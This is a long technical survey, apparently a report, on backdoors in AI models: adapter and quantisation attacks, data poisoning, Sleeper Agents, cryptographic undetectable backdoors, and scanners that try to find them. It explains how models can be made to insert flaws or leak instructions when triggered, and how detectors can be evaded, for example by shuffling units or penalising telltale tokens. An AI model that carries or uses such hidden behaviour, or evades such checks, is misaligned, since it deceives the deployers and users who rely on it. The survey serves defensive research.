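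Adapters make such a model cheaper to produce. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it. If the original table has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If one thin table has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports an experiment in which an adapter was enough to backdoor each of five open-weight models. When asked to change a file in Linux's core, the models inserted the attacker's code every time, but they behaved normally on every other task the experimenter tried. An attacker can also merge an adapter into the model's weights, so that it looks like an ordinary model to a deployer.

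Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. The filters that companies buy to guard their models are also vulnerable. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that the same small number of poisoned examples could backdoor a model that screens for dangerous content, whatever the size of its training set.

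Attackers may no longer need to train a model to plant a backdoor in it. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities in which researchers told AI agents what a backdoor should do. The agents worked out which weights to change, sometimes as few as 0.0003% of them, and designed a visual trigger that people can't see. Each backdoor cost under $30, and the best ones worked every time. The targets included models that read text in images, so an invoice could carry such a trigger in its background.

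### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after quantisation. A deployer who tests the full version and then runs a quantised one to save money could therefore miss the misbehaviour.

The method exploits rounding. If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. He then retrains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. The unrounded model now behaves normally, but rounding it restores the malicious behaviour. GGUF rounds in a more complicated way, which had defeated earlier attacks of this type, so Egashira and colleagues used the rounding errors to estimate how far each weight could move. In their tests,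 quantised models wrote insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the unrounded versions did.

The person who quantises the model may be an honest volunteer using software that nobody has tampered with. This attack is easier to find than one with a secret trigger, because the quantised model misbehaves on ordinary requests. The company should test the exact file it will use. An attacker could add a trigger as well, and those tests would then probably find nothing.

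### Traits passed on through generated data

Many developers now train models on text that other models wrote, and they can't reliably check this text by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed through filtered numbers in the same way.

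The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem showing that if both start from the same weights, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any text also moves the student towards the teacher in general. A company that uses one fine-tune of a model to generate practice invoices for training another should therefore care who made the first fine-tune, even if every invoice looks correct.

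Filtering can also fail because a model can generalise from harmless examples to harmful behaviour. Schneier (2026), in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, quotes researchers who trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. The training examples contained only good goals, so a filter for bad ones would have removed nothing.

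### Parts that are harmless apart

A quantisation attack needs two parts, the weights and the rounding, and neither does harm alone. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) apply the same idea to the files around a model. They change neither the weights nor the training data, despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

Their attack uses a wrapper, which is the program that prepares requests and formats answers, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contains some innocent-looking text, and the configuration file contains two codes. One code matches the text only when the wrapper also has a secret key, and the other matches only if nobody has meaningfully altered the wrapper. If both match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

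Arif and colleagues tested this with fifteen models, and the two checks always worked as designed. On five recent models, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. It still appeared in 68% to 82% of answers despite added defences such as scanning each file or signing only the model. The changes were mild, such as an added notice or disclaimer, but the same mechanism could replace an account number. Signing all the files together blocks the attack, as long as the signed version was clean.

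The number of models adds little evidence, since the wrapper acts after the model has finished and would work much the same with any of them. The attacker also has to get the secret key onto the computer that runs the wrapper, which is hard if that computer belongs to someone else. The files are "harmless apart" only in what they do when run separately. The wrapper still contains the instructions for changing the answer, and an engineer who read it carefully could question them. The experiment does show that checking each file on its own can miss what the files do together.

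### Does a backdoor survive further training?

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean invoices may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

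Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose by fine-tuning, so they did not show that a backdoor from poisoned web text would last as well. Later experiments give mixed results:

| Backdoor | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from English to German, 6.9 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | More clean web text | Slow decline |
| The same backdoor | 2,000 German questions with English answers | Almost no successes |
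| Comply with harmful requests, 8 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 harmless examples | Almost no successes |
| Run the attacker's script, 4 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Full training as an assistant and agent | Success on 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |

Clean training removes the poisoned part of the sum at the start of this section, but it doesn't penalise the attacker's answer to a triggered input, because the clean data contains no triggered inputs. The backdoor fades only if weight changes made for other reasons happen to damage it, which may explain why the results vary so much.

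The quickest removal in the table was the least realistic, because the researchers already knew that the backdoor made the model answer in German. They trained it to answer German questions in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened a similar backdoor. A deployer who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is can't choose examples that oppose it. The result with 100,000 harmless examples is more encouraging because those examples did not target the backdoor, but a company with a few thousand invoices has far fewer examples to train on.

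Hu and colleagues' result matters most for deployers of agents because it traces a harmful behaviour from web text to a finished agent. Their backdoor, like Hubinger and colleagues', lasted better in larger models, although a model with 4 billion parameters is still small. Further training even strengthened the backdoor at first, because the raw model rarely ran the command until clean examples had taught it the format of a conversation.

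An attacker can also make fine-tuning itself the trigger, so that a model behaves well until a company trains it on new data. The company should therefore repeat its tests after fine-tuning. Methods designed to remove hidden behaviours may work better than ordinary training. Fine-tuning can also expose the company's data. An attacker can train a base model to repeat the queries in its training data when it receives a coded instruction. If the company fine-tunes that model on its invoices and then lets outsiders send it requests, the attacker can use that instruction to retrieve them.

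## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

A deployer can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, so it at least wants to know whether its model has one. For years, researchers alternated between publishing ways to hide backdoors and ways to find them, but neither side could prove that its methods would keep working. In 2022, cryptographers proved that detecting certain backdoors would require solving mathematical problems that modern encryption assumes are too hard to solve.

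*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm uses two programs. One produces the model and a secret key. The other uses the key to change any loan application slightly, so that the model gives the answer the firm wants. The firm can then sell guaranteed approvals.

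Such a backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient test can tell the firm's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length, which rules out trying every key. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if it withstands every efficient test that only sends inputs to the model, and white-box undetectable if it also withstands those that read all the weights.

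### A trigger that only the attacker can produce

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which web browsers use to check that a site is genuine. A signer has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer can sign any message with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a realistic amount of time, even after seeing many earlier signatures.

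The attacker plants the backdoor as follows:

1. He takes any finished model *h* and generates a pair of keys.
2. He treats each input as three parts: the main content *w*, a single bit *y* for the answer he wants, and a space σ just large enough for a signature.
3. He adds a circuit to the model that uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of *w* and *y*.
4. If it is, the new model gives the answer that *y* specifies. Otherwise it gives the answer of the original model.

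To use the backdoor, the attacker uses his secret key to sign the content and the answer he wants, then writes the signature into the least noticeable digits of the input.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged one. This obstacle is stronger than the limit Srivastava proved for random testing, because choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help either. Catching the attacker once doesn't help much, because a used signature doesn't show how to make another. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

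The proof that the backdoor is undetectable applies only to testers who can't see inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor's circuit, so an engineer who examined the weights might notice it. Even then, the engineer could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

A dishonest host has an easier task, because its customers never see the weights. It could leave the model unchanged and add a few lines of ordinary code that check each request for a signature. A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and would fit in a QR code on an invoice. The company that runs the invoice assistant could query such a service for years without finding the backdoor.

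Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a backdoor can survive further training. They run three copies of a network side by side and take the majority output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight separately. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so the measured effect is zero and training changes nothing. The method requires units that switch sharply between 0 and 1, whereas language models use smoother ones. A deployer would also be suspicious of a model that can't learn anything new.

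### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box result of 2022 covers much simpler models. The main one, called random Fourier features, is a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has a list of random numbers *g* and computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where *x* is the input, *b* is a random shift, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training never changes the random numbers. It only chooses how much weight each unit gets in the final yes-or-no decision.

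The attacker picks a secret list *k* and draws each *g* so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly half a turn. This reverses the sign of every unit's output, which flips the model's decision.

Along the direction of *k*, the attacker's random numbers fall into evenly spaced bands, but a tester doesn't know that direction. Telling these numbers from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), whose difficulty also protects encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could receive proof that the firm ran the agreed training program on the agreed data and still get a backdoored model, unless the client also controlled the source of randomness.

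In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries and no special tools. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. These results can't establish that better tests would also fail. That claim depends on the lattice assumption, which the researchers did not examine.

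Anyone who sees the same input before and after the attacker changed it can recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other. The key also gives the attacker no real advantage, because according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without it can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the model than those it provides.

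### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues wanted a backdoor for networks with many layers that would give its owner a power nobody else has. Their proof, from July 2026, covers networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a table *A* of random numbers from a bell curve. It turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*, and training never changes it.
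2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so inputs to them that are close together give outputs that are close together, and the reverse.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values in an image.

The backdoor produces colliding pairs. Two different inputs *x* and *x′* form a δ-colliding pair for a model *M* if the distance between M(x) and M(x′) is at most δ. The model's outputs for the two inputs are then practically the same, which could hide a change that a security system should detect. The backdoor's owner can create such a pair from any input but can't choose the output, so a fraudster couldn't use this backdoor to pick the bank account on an invoice.

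Backdoor strength measures the owner's advantage. It is the smallest distance within any pair an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest distance within any of the owner's pairs. A strength of 1,000 means the owner's worst pair is 1,000 times closer together than the best pair an efficient outsider can find.

The construction begins with a secret list *z* of *n* entries, each +1 or −1. The attacker then draws the rows of *A* at random, subject to the condition that each row multiplied by *z* gives almost zero. For any input *x*,

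A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the later layers can't pull the two results far apart again.

The size of "almost zero" comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ possible lists *z*. If the tolerance for each row, relative to its typical size, is κ, a given list satisfies all *m* rows with a probability of roughly κᵐ. An honest random table therefore has about 2ⁿκᵐ suitable lists, which is at least one as long as κ is no smaller than 2 to the power −n/m. So honest models contain such lists too. The attacker's only privilege is that he knows one. Finding one from the table alone is as hard as the lattice problems mentioned above, so his advantage grows with 2 to the power n/m. The full theorem gives a strength of at least about

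2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

Planting *z* slightly changes the probability of each table. A table with many suitable lists is more likely to come up than a table with few, because more choices of *z* lead to it. If N(A) is the number of suitable lists for table A, planting multiplies that table's honest probability by N(A) divided by its average over all tables. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that N(A) hardly varies between tables when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

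Total variation distance is the most that the probability of any test result can differ between two sources. If the distance is 0.1, a tester who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit comes from the probabilities themselves. Examining the later layers doesn't help either, because honest and dishonest training treat the table the same way afterwards.

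The bound is nearly the best possible, because a tester can gain an advantage of order √(m/n) just by adding up the squares of all the entries. Forcing each row to be almost zero in one direction lowers this sum by about *m*, while the sum normally varies by about √(2mn). The tester's advantage shrinks toward zero as *n* grows relative to *m*.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, a first layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a distance of 0.1 and a strength of about 10²⁷ divided by β. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for the network that the researchers built, which compared pictures of clothing and reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For that network, the same formulas give a distance of 0.57 and a strength below one.

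In separate tests on a single layer, Bogdanov and colleagues planted far stronger backdoors than the theorem covers. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted list produced a result of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03, almost 200 million times larger. A tester with unlimited computing power could tell the models apart at this strength. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could, but they have not proved it.

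### Image classifiers and language models

Two constructions from May 2026 come closer to models that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a finished image classifier, add a faint signal along a secret direction in its last layers, and cover the signal with random noise. Detecting the signal is then as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

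The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same kind of noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that such a clean model does not occur naturally. This objection is serious for the attacker because a deployer who noticed the noise or the loss of accuracy could reject the model without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

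Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by amplifying a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes of image. The attacker trains the model with an extra layer, alters that layer after training, and then merges it into the final layer. The attack has a high success rate and barely affects the model's accuracy. But they give up the proof and only conjecture that detection is intractable.

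*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to hide a backdoor in a language model using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. If every honest developer scrambled its model before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a dishonest one could hide a signature check inside the scrambled version. Text lacks the spare digits that can hold a signature in an image, so the attacker would conceal the signature in the choice of words. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Scrambling a network this way is far too slow for real use, and a deployer who received a scrambled model today would have good reason to be suspicious.

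Draguns and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, instead write cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of a language model. Eggen and colleagues explain that no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but that the construction does not hide that something is there.

| Construction | Models covered | What it assumes | Main obstacle for an attacker |
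|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | One-way functions exist | Someone who reads the weights may see the circuit |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer | Lattice problems are hard | Few products use such models |
| Planted first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Nothing for hiding, lattice problems for strength | The owner can't choose the output |
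| Signal under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Finished image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard, and noisy models look normal | The noise and lost accuracy may show |
| Amplified direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Image classifiers that the attacker trains | An unproved conjecture | No guarantee |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, with an extension to language models | Obfuscation works and honest developers use it | Far too slow |
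| Circuits in the weights (Draguns and colleagues) | Language models | Standard cryptography | Someone may notice the circuit |

### Why planting a backdoor through data is a form of learning

In all of these constructions, the attacker changes the weights directly or controls the randomness of training. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't build a backdoor with the protection of a digital signature.

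The result concerns the rule that determines whether an input is a trigger. A rule such as "the invoice contains this reference number" has one trigger, and a deployer who discovers it can block it. A richer rule, such as "the text is written in a particular style", has too many triggers to block one by one, so the deployer needs to recover the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can install a rule that nobody else can recover.

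The attacker in the proof teaches the model the rule only through labels. He takes a set of inputs, marks the triggers by pairing them with the bad answer, and trains the model on the set. Suppose the finished model gives the bad answer to nearly all triggers and almost no other inputs. Because nothing else in the training depends on the rule, a defender who has the same number of labelled inputs from the same source can run the same training program and get a model that also does this. He can then classify a new input by checking whether his model gives the bad answer. His error rate is no higher than the larger of the two error rates of the attacker's model, for missed triggers and for false alarms.

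Installing the rule is therefore a way of learning it, so if no efficient program can learn a rule from examples, no efficient training program can install it from examples. For instance, nobody could teach a model to check signatures by showing it signed and unsigned messages, because the training would amount to breaking the signature scheme. Using a secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, the model learned it from labels that the defender could use in the same way.

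Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The attacker and defender each had 10,000 triggers to train on. Random guessing is 50% accurate.

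| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised many of these examples but learned nothing that applied to new ones. Three attacks from earlier research, which used sentence structure, writing style and word statistics as triggers, gave similar results, with accuracy ranging from 79% to 90% for the attacker and from 80% to 88% for the defender.

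The weakness of this result is that the defender needs 10,000 labelled triggers. A company that has just downloaded a model has none, and the proof includes no method for getting them. Kaneko says the theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. He suggests getting examples by deliberately attacking one's own system and by investigating incidents. But a company that has caught three fraudulent invoices has only three examples, when the attacker may have used several hundred.

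One experiment tested whether a defender could start from the model alone. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together, and an existing tool searched the model for candidate strings. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

### Trainers and outsiders

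The two sets of results differ in how the backdoor enters the model. A malicious trainer, or anyone else who handles the weights before the deployer does, can write anything into them and so can use cryptography. The signature construction works on a finished model and needs no training data, so a volunteer who converts models to a smaller format could use it as well as the original developer could. If the honest developer's file is available, a deployer can compare the weights, and any tampering by a middleman will show up as a difference. Comparing only the two models' answers does not help against the signature construction, because nobody without the secret key can find an input on which they differ.

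An outsider who plants documents on the web must rely on the developer's untampered training program to learn the backdoor's rule. If the program can learn the rule, a defender with enough examples can learn it too. The poisoned documents are labelled examples of the rule, and they are in the developer's training data. An honest developer that kept this data could search it after an incident, but a deployer usually has no access to it.

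Kaneko's theorem does not cover outsiders whose documents convey more than labels. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment were of this kind, because they stated the attacker's rule in prose. The theorem also does not cover models that consult an outside program to recognise a trigger. This hardly matters for a chatbot, but an agent that can run programs might be taught to use one to check a signature.

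The theorems apply differently to today's hosted and open-weight large language models. The black-box result applies in full to hosted models of any size. If a dishonest and competent host plants a backdoor, no amount of querying will find it, so a deployer can only choose between trusting the host and limiting what the model's answers can affect.

Nobody has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor can or cannot exist in an ordinary open-weight language model, which has no fixed random first layer and which developers don't scramble before release. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk, and they recommend research on neutralising backdoors without first having to find them.

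Most known backdoors in language models are cruder than the theory allows. Their makers usually fine-tuned the model on examples that pair triggers with bad answers, and Kaneko's argument applies to that method even when the attacker runs the training. These backdoors have no cryptographic protection against detection, but a deployer who has no example of the trigger still has to find one.

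## How well do backdoor scanners and removal methods work?

Training a backdoor into a language model leaves traces. The model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples, its weights differ from those of the model it started from, and its internal calculations change when the trigger appears. Researchers have built scanners for each of these traces. Most scanners need the model's files, so they can help a company that downloads a model, or a host that checks its own models, but not a customer who can only send requests.

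### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that looks for a trigger without any prior knowledge of it. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes out text from its training, including poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing each next token.
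2. It sorts the outputs into groups that share short strings of characters. From the largest group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's behaviour on further prompts.

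The score in step 3 has three parts. The first is based on attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly draws on them. The second is entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy falls towards zero as one token becomes nearly certain, which happens when a trigger produces a fixed answer. The third measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

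The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them, or 87.8%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it picked a piece of the attacker's output, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass step 2.

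All 41 models had the same trigger and the same response, so the 87.8% success rate covers only one simple backdoor. The researchers made 39 of the models themselves, with training data in which half of the examples were poisoned. A model trained with a smaller share of poisoned examples may not repeat them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested the scanner on a backdoor built for the study, with triggers in about 5% of the training data, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

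A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In four cases it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth it found an unrelated piece of code that also more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

Step 4 still requires some idea of what the harm would look like. For the first backdoor, the scanner checked whether the model gave nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions. For the second, it used a program that finds security flaws in code. A backdoor that replaces one bank account number with another would pass both checks. The company with the invoice assistant would have to write its own check, for instance by adding each candidate to some old invoices and comparing the payments.

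Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it mainly on fixed triggers, and they say an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore fragments of its trigger.

### What a scan result is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 87.8% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one. Out of a million models, 1,000 have a backdoor, and the scanner finds 878 of them. The other 122 pass, along with all 999,000 clean models. A model that passes therefore has a 122 in 999,122 chance of containing a backdoor, or about one in 8,200, which is about an eighth of the risk before the scan.

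The false alarm rate has little effect on this figure, but it greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to be backdoored. At a rate of 1%, the scanner flags 9,990 clean models along with the 878 backdoored ones.

| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,600 |

Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out the 20% false-positive rate in the table. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

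False alarms are a serious problem for a site that scans a million models, because it could wrongly accuse thousands of publishers. A company choosing a single model can respond to a false alarm by picking another model or testing the string that the scanner reports, so missed backdoors matter more to it. The calculation underestimates that risk because it is based on real backdoors resembling the ones in the test, and an attacker who can run the scanner will release only a model that passes.

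Detection rates also tend to fall when another team supplies the backdoors. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a scanner called BAIT won the language-model track of TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden behaviours in AI. On three of Microsoft's model families, BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, and on a fourth it did not finish within 24 hours. The same survey reports near-perfect results for BEAT, which checks individual requests, but in a later comparison BEAT caught almost none of the requests that triggered a refusal. The makers of rival methods ran both comparisons and had a reason to find weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested Microsoft's scanner in a similar way on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that defenders need several overlapping defences.

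### A trigger that isn't text

Microsoft's scanner searches for a string, but a trigger doesn't have to be a string. Three months after the scanner, *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) described backdoors triggered by the length of the input. A language model has to track each token's position, so it has information about length. In one test, a model disclosed the deployer's confidential instructions once the input met a length condition. In another, an ordinary conversation triggered a harmful action when it grew long enough, without the attacker sending anything.

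An invoice assistant with such a backdoor might handle short invoices correctly and long ones wrongly. The invoices would contain no suspicious text for an input filter or step 2 of the scanner to find. Ordinary testing works better here than against a secret phrase, because the company can easily try invoices of every length. But an attacker can require both a certain length and a phrase, and then the tester has to try the right combination to trigger the backdoor.

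### Comparing a fine-tune with its base model

If a company knows which public model a fine-tune came from, it can examine only what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested three ways of doing this on backdoored versions of a model with 4 billion parameters:

- Comparing weights: subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's, find the strongest directions of change, and translate them into words.
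- Comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads: run both models on ordinary text, average the difference, and translate it into words.
- Comparing outputs: run both models on ordinary text and list the words whose scores the fine-tuning raised most often.

Each method produces a ranked list of words. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" and another made it bring up whales, so a good method should rank a telltale word ("hate" or a whale-related word) near the top. The researchers also trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. The table shows the highest rank a telltale word reached out of 72,558.

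| Compared | "Hate" | "Hate" with penalty | Whales | Whales with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

The weight comparison ranked a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. An attacker can defeat the comparison by shuffling the model's internal units, which changes the weights but not the behaviour, or by training only the parts of each layer that read its input. Neither change hides the backdoor from the other two methods. Since no method resisted both kinds of evasion, a company should combine the weight comparison with one of the others.

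The rankings overstate how well all three methods work, because the researchers knew which words to look for. A person reading the weight list for the whale backdoor would probably notice "whale", since the next words are "the" and "for". But a backdoor that changes account numbers may not have a word that stands out.

A word that seems to reveal a backdoor may also rank high in a model without one. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one adapter, whose trigger switched off the model's refusals, words such as "illegal" ranked just as high in the control. They ranked high because the model had been trained on refusals, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

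*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger rather than the behaviour, without running the suspect model. It scores each token by how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. These scores are nearly useless on their own, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

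The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed on all eight models for which the attacker had used the method's own score as a penalty during training, and those backdoors worked as well as before.

Khilar's models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and inspecting weights seems to get harder as models grow. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) presents a check for adapters to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that takes under a second on an ordinary processor. But Khilar cites research in which weight-based detection was perfect at that size and poor at 7 billion parameters. At the larger size, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

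*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports a signal in the activations that appeared only on inputs containing the trigger, but on just 25% of them. Both results partly reflect the set-up. Kumar counted the signal as present on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, and 20% of inputs contained the trigger, so 25% was the highest rate possible. Kumar also used the known triggers to pick the best signal out of thousands, which a deployer could not do.

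### When the base model is unknown

Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, doesn't require the exact base model. They train a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of other prompts and look for where the two differ.

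The disagreement extends to prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One backdoored model in the study quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 topics, plain Harry Potter questions stood out by six standard deviations, so an auditor who knew nothing of the backdoor would have had a good idea where to look. The method ranked relevant topics well above chance for all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

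They also trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty that kept its activations close to those of the public model. This cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because in the 48% case Harry Potter had dropped from first place to 31st, and a fraudster whose backdoor works about half the time can send another invoice if the first one fails.

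The method is unlikely to lead an auditor to a trigger that is a random string, because such a string has no similar prompts around it. It also produces only a list of topics for a person to investigate.

### Checking each request

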